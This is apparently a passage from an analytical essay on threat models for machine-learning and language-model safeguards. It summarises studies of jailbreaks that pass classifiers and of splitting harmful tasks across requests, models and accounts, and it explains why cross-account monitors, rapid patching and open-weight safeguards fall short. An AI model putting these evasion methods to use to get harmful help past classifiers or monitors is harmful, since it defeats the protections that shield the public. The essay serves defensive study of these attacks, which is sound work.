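Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers rely on simple tactics and that companies therefore give little priority to the defences researchers propose. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They also studied some 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old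 tricks.

This evidence is incomplete because the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. If a gradient attack had made the detector confident that a phishing page was safe, the page would not have been in the sample. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they have not proved the claim in their title, writing, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Attackers often cannot compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that an attacker trying to evade a network intrusion detector has no access to its internals, and that such detectors are not built for outsiders to query. But attackers can still search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who follows the same strategy as a gradient attack but picks candidate changes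 at random and keeps the best.

Researchers usually judge how expensive an attack is by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. If a day of an expert's time costs more than 300 queries, the third-placed team may have had the cheaper attack. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

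A company can also limit the feedback attackers get. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, the first of which blocked large-scale attacks such as repeated querying. The final decision combined several layers and was delayed. An attacker had to get past every layer without promptly learning which one had stopped the last attempt. In the attacks on language-model defences described earlier, the attackers had a much easier task because they received a result after every query.

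### A broken refusal and a useful answer

An attacker who gets past a refusal still needs a good answer. Researchers call the ability a model loses when jailbroken the "jailbreak tax", and for a time it looked like an extra layer of protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The jailbreaks came from bounty participants, government testers and published papers, and 19 of them disguised the request with a cipher. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice science questions, tried ten ways of asking, and kept the best score.

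Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Haiku often failed to decode the ciphers at all. Accuracy fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions that only required recall.

For an attacker, the same jailbreak has to do two things:

∃a: a gets past the safeguards and the answer is still useful.

Saying that one jailbreak both gets past the safeguards and leaves the answer useful is a stronger claim than saying that some jailbreak does each, because those could be two different jailbreaks. One elaborate cipher got between 52% and 92% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Many simpler jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy but rarely got through. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that the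 UK institute developed in February 2026, got 92% to 100% of the requests past the classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on the jailbreak tax. This is sound advice because an attacker can choose the jailbreak with the lowest tax, and the average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to that one. The tax may remain substantial for longer tasks, though. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues also studied only one family of models and assumed that harmless questions are a fair stand-in for harmful ones.

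### Attackers who are not limited to small changes

In 2018, most papers on defending image classifiers assumed that the attacker receives a random photograph and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers with these rules, and looked for but did not find a real product whose attackers would have to follow them.

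Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to evade the software that recognises it, but can crop the picture heavily because viewers will tolerate the cropping. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A malware author can change any part of a program as long as the program still does its job. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over and doesn't need the few subtle stickers used in the popular example.

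The defender in these cases needs a claim with a different range:

∀x ∀ small δ: f handles x + δ correctly (the usual claim)

∀x′ that serves the attacker's purpose: f handles x′ correctly (the claim a defender needs)

The set in the lower line depends on what the attacker must preserve. Gilmer and colleagues list several possibilities, from changes that nobody can detect, to inputs that only have to look genuine, to no restriction at all. Even undetectable changes are hard to capture with a limit on pixel changes, because shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but changes most of the pixel values.

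### From every query to every sequence

Claims about language models usually allow any text up to some length, so they already avoid this problem. But they often treat each query separately. The two claims are

∀q: the reply to q is harmless

∀n ∀q₁, …, qₙ: the replies to q₁, …, qₙ are harmless when combined

The upper line is the special case n = 1 of the lower one, so the lower line implies it. The upper line does not imply the lower one when individually harmless answers add up to a harmful result. If the attacker can use several models, they also choose a model for each query, and the lower line has to cover every sequence of query-model pairs.

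Developers' threat reports describe attackers who divide their work into requests that look harmless individually. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a case reported by OpenAI in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models for each step of recruitment. A request for a cover letter is harmless by itself. In a 2025 case reported by Anthropic, attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets, and a separate program split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

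An early experiment showed that an adversary can give the parts of a harmful task to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) used 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model, which would have refused to add the flaw, wrote a secure program. A weaker open model, which could seldom write the program itself, then added the flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of the tasks, while neither exceeded about 3% alone, even when the researchers split the task into the same two steps. The strong model never produced anything harmful, so better refusals would not have helped.

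Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested newer models on fifty biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting each question into harmless-looking parts raised it to 50.6%. Some of the 50.6% is guesswork, because the questions were multiple-choice and a weak model put together the final answer. Ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused far less often, so splitting seems to help most where refusals are strongest.

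*Magnet* (2026) split tasks across separate agent sessions on nine models and reports an average success rate of 37.4%, but splitting them made no meaningful difference for some models.

### From each attacker to any attacker

A developer may have good evidence that each attacker will probably fail. The public is safe from a given misuse only if all of them fail. With i for an attacker, the two guarantees are

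∀i: Pr [attacker i succeeds] ≤ δ

Pr [∃i: attacker i succeeds] ≤ δ

The difference is the same as with secret randomness, where any given attack could be unlikely to work even though some attack was certain to work. Sharing makes this difference more serious. In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers with a 0.3% chance each, only about three will have a universal jailbreak if they keep their discoveries to themselves. If they share, all of them, including the least skilled, can use a jailbreak that any one of them finds.

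Sharing also gives the defender more chances to notice an attack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor to detect split tasks and had people attack it for two months. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers had reused variants of the same text across accounts.

### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

A filter that reads only the current query cannot enforce a claim about sequences of queries, so the defender has to keep a record of past ones. The simplest way is to keep a separate record for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues stored each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them together. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 50% is guessing. For tasks split across requests, this chance rose from 71% when the model judged requests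 separately to 86% when it judged them together. An attacker could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless requests, and the method fails if the attacker keeps opening new accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues therefore built a monitor that looks for misuse across accounts. In their attack, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b directed several GPT-5.2 agents, each of which saw one innocent-looking piece of a hacking exercise. The open model solved none of the exercises alone but up to 40% with the agents' help, and a standard monitor caught this attack a fifth as often as earlier attacks. The new monitor groups similar conversations from different users, adds up weak signs of misuse, and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. It detected attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for 99% of traffic, but its advantage shrank as the volume of harmless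 traffic grew.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved that there is a limit to this approach. Suppose three accounts that the service cannot link each ask for one harmless piece of a dangerous task. They may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. In symbols,

∃ two situations ∀ monitor: the monitor acts the same in both, but only one contains an attack.

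A monitor can still block all three requests, but it would then also refuse the strangers. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies that were allowed to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests of this kind. Each either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit on refusals. The proven result is worse for the defender when attackers can retry after a refusal.

These results are consistent with the success of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, whose monitor relied on similarities that remained between the pieces of the attack. Sun and colleagues studied the harder case where ordinary users make exactly the same requests as the attacker. In that case, the defender needs information from outside the traffic, such as verified identities, or a way to make new accounts expensive.

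### Patching as a sequence of rounds

So far the defence has stayed the same while the attacker worked. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can replace it after an attack, and can often promise that

∀ observed attack a ∃f′: f′ resists a.

This is a weak promise, because a developer can block any single prompt once it is known. It does not even guarantee that any single version resists everything observed so far. If a prompt without digits gets past the filter that blocks digits, the developer might switch to the other filter, which stops that prompt but lets the ones with digits back in.

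A useful patch has to stop attacks that resemble the observed one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could build such a patch from a single example. The researchers gave the defender one successful prompt from each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per kind, which the researchers used to train the filter in front of the target model. They tested the filter on new prompts of the same kinds and on altered versions that it had not seen.

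Averaged over three target models, the best method reduced the success rate more than 240-fold on the same kinds of prompt and more than 15-fold on the altered versions, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. About 12% of all the test attacks succeeded when the filter had no imitations, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set.

The altered versions were set in advance, however, so nobody attacked the patched filter after studying it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it. Their test supports a claim about the next variant of a known jailbreak, which unskilled attackers often try, but it is much weaker evidence about an expert's next attack.

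### Resilience and its deadline

*Position* turns the idea of recovering from attacks into a definition. The set of attack types known to the attacker grows over time, and the defence may update itself from the altered inputs it receives. It is "adversarially resilient" if it meets four conditions:

1. The error rate under previously seen types of attack stays below a limit.
2. When a new type appears, the error rate under it stays below a second, looser limit.
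3. Within a fixed time Δt, the error rate under the new type falls below the first limit.
4. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stays high throughout.

The third condition depends on the order of its quantifiers:

∀ new attack type ∃Δt: the defence recovers within Δt (every attack has its own delay)

∃Δt ∀ new attack type: the defence recovers within Δt (one deadline covers them all)

A promise to fix every attack eventually allows a different recovery time for each attack. Resilience requires a single deadline that holds for all attacks, which is much harder to test because it covers types that nobody has invented yet. Even a defence that always meets its deadline may spend a lot of time with only a weaker guarantee. If a new type of attack appears every ten days and recovery takes three days, the weaker guarantee applies 30% of the time.

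Learning from attacks as they arrive creates three problems. The defender does not know the correct labels of altered inputs, an attacker can send misleading inputs to spoil the update, and training against a new attack can weaken resistance to old ones. *Position* therefore proposes an easier goal called continual adaptive robustness. In this setting, the defender learns how each new type of attack works, for example from a published paper, and can generate its own training examples. This removes the first two problems, but the defender still does not learn about attacks that their inventors keep secret.

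### When a fast patch is enough

A patch helps only after somebody has noticed the attack, and it cannot undo answers the model has already given. Peng and colleagues conclude that rapid response suits cases where developers identify jailbreaks quickly and each failure does limited harm.

If a monitor notices each use of a jailbreak with an independent probability of 20%, attackers will get an average of four uses before the first detection. At 1%, they will get an average of 99. They can also keep using the jailbreak while the developer prepares a fix. A company fighting spam can accept either figure, but four uses may already be too many if one answer could supply the missing step for a biological weapon. If the monitor cannot recognise a particular jailbreak at all, its misses are not independent and it may never detect that jailbreak.

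If an attack needs weeks of help from the model, the developer has time to stop it on the second day, even if the first day's answers were useful. Attackers may also try a new jailbreak on something minor before using it for something dangerous, which gives a monitor an early chance to catch it.

### Models that the developer cannot recall

Patching requires control of the model. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's classifier in June 2026, every user got the new version. OpenAI says it works in rapid feedback loops with British and American government testers, fixing the weaknesses they report.

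With open weights, a new release adds a version without removing the old ones. If the developer has published f₁, …, fₜ, an attacker needs only

∃s ≤ t ∃a: B(fₛ, q, a).

Safeguards in an open-weight model would have to resist every attack that anyone discovers after its release, without patches, account bans or monitoring. Later versions can make the attacker's task easier but never harder. The attacker has the weights, so the assumption of full knowledge is realistic. Jones and colleagues note that an attacker may not need a jailbreak, since further training can remove a model's refusals.

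The remaining protection is that the model may lack the capability to do serious harm, but this protection can weaken too. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, an open model that could do very little alone became useful to an attacker when combined with a stronger hosted model. A developer who tests an open model by itself would miss this, and the result could change whenever another company releases a better model.

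### Worst-case and likely attackers

One reason to model likely attackers is that defences cost money and reduce accuracy. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. Others were demonstrations by academics, and it was unclear who else would want to carry them out.

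A defence may also succeed without stopping every attack. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, an attacker gains R when an attack succeeds, loses L when it fails, and pays c for each attempt. Leaving aside the cost of setting up, attacking is worthwhile only if the success rate exceeds

(c + L)/(R + L).

With a gain of $10, a loss of $4 from occasional bans and a cost of $1, the threshold is about 36%. A filter that cuts the success rate from 50% to 30% would make the attack unprofitable, but it would still fail a worst-case test because some attempts would work. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly defend research on defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

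The same formula shows where this reasoning fails. For an attacker who values success at $1 million, the threshold is about one in 200,000, and no current safeguard for language models has been shown to keep every kind of attack below such a rate. Records of past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones, because they contain only the attacks that somebody noticed and because AI agents can now do some of the expert work that made attacks expensive. Sharing prompts also weakens the argument, since an unskilled attacker can copy a prompt that a skilled one spent weeks finding.

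A developer can combine the two approaches by using evidence about real attackers to decide what belongs in A and what access to grant, then testing against the worst attack within those limits. The old tests with small pixel changes set both limits wrongly for many products, because they gave the attacker gradients that real attackers lacked and ruled out the crude changes that real attackers made. For a hosted chatbot, a better test would withhold the weights but let the attacker use many accounts, split up tasks, get help from other models and adapt to every reply. For an open-weight model, it would also let the attacker use the weights and train the model further.
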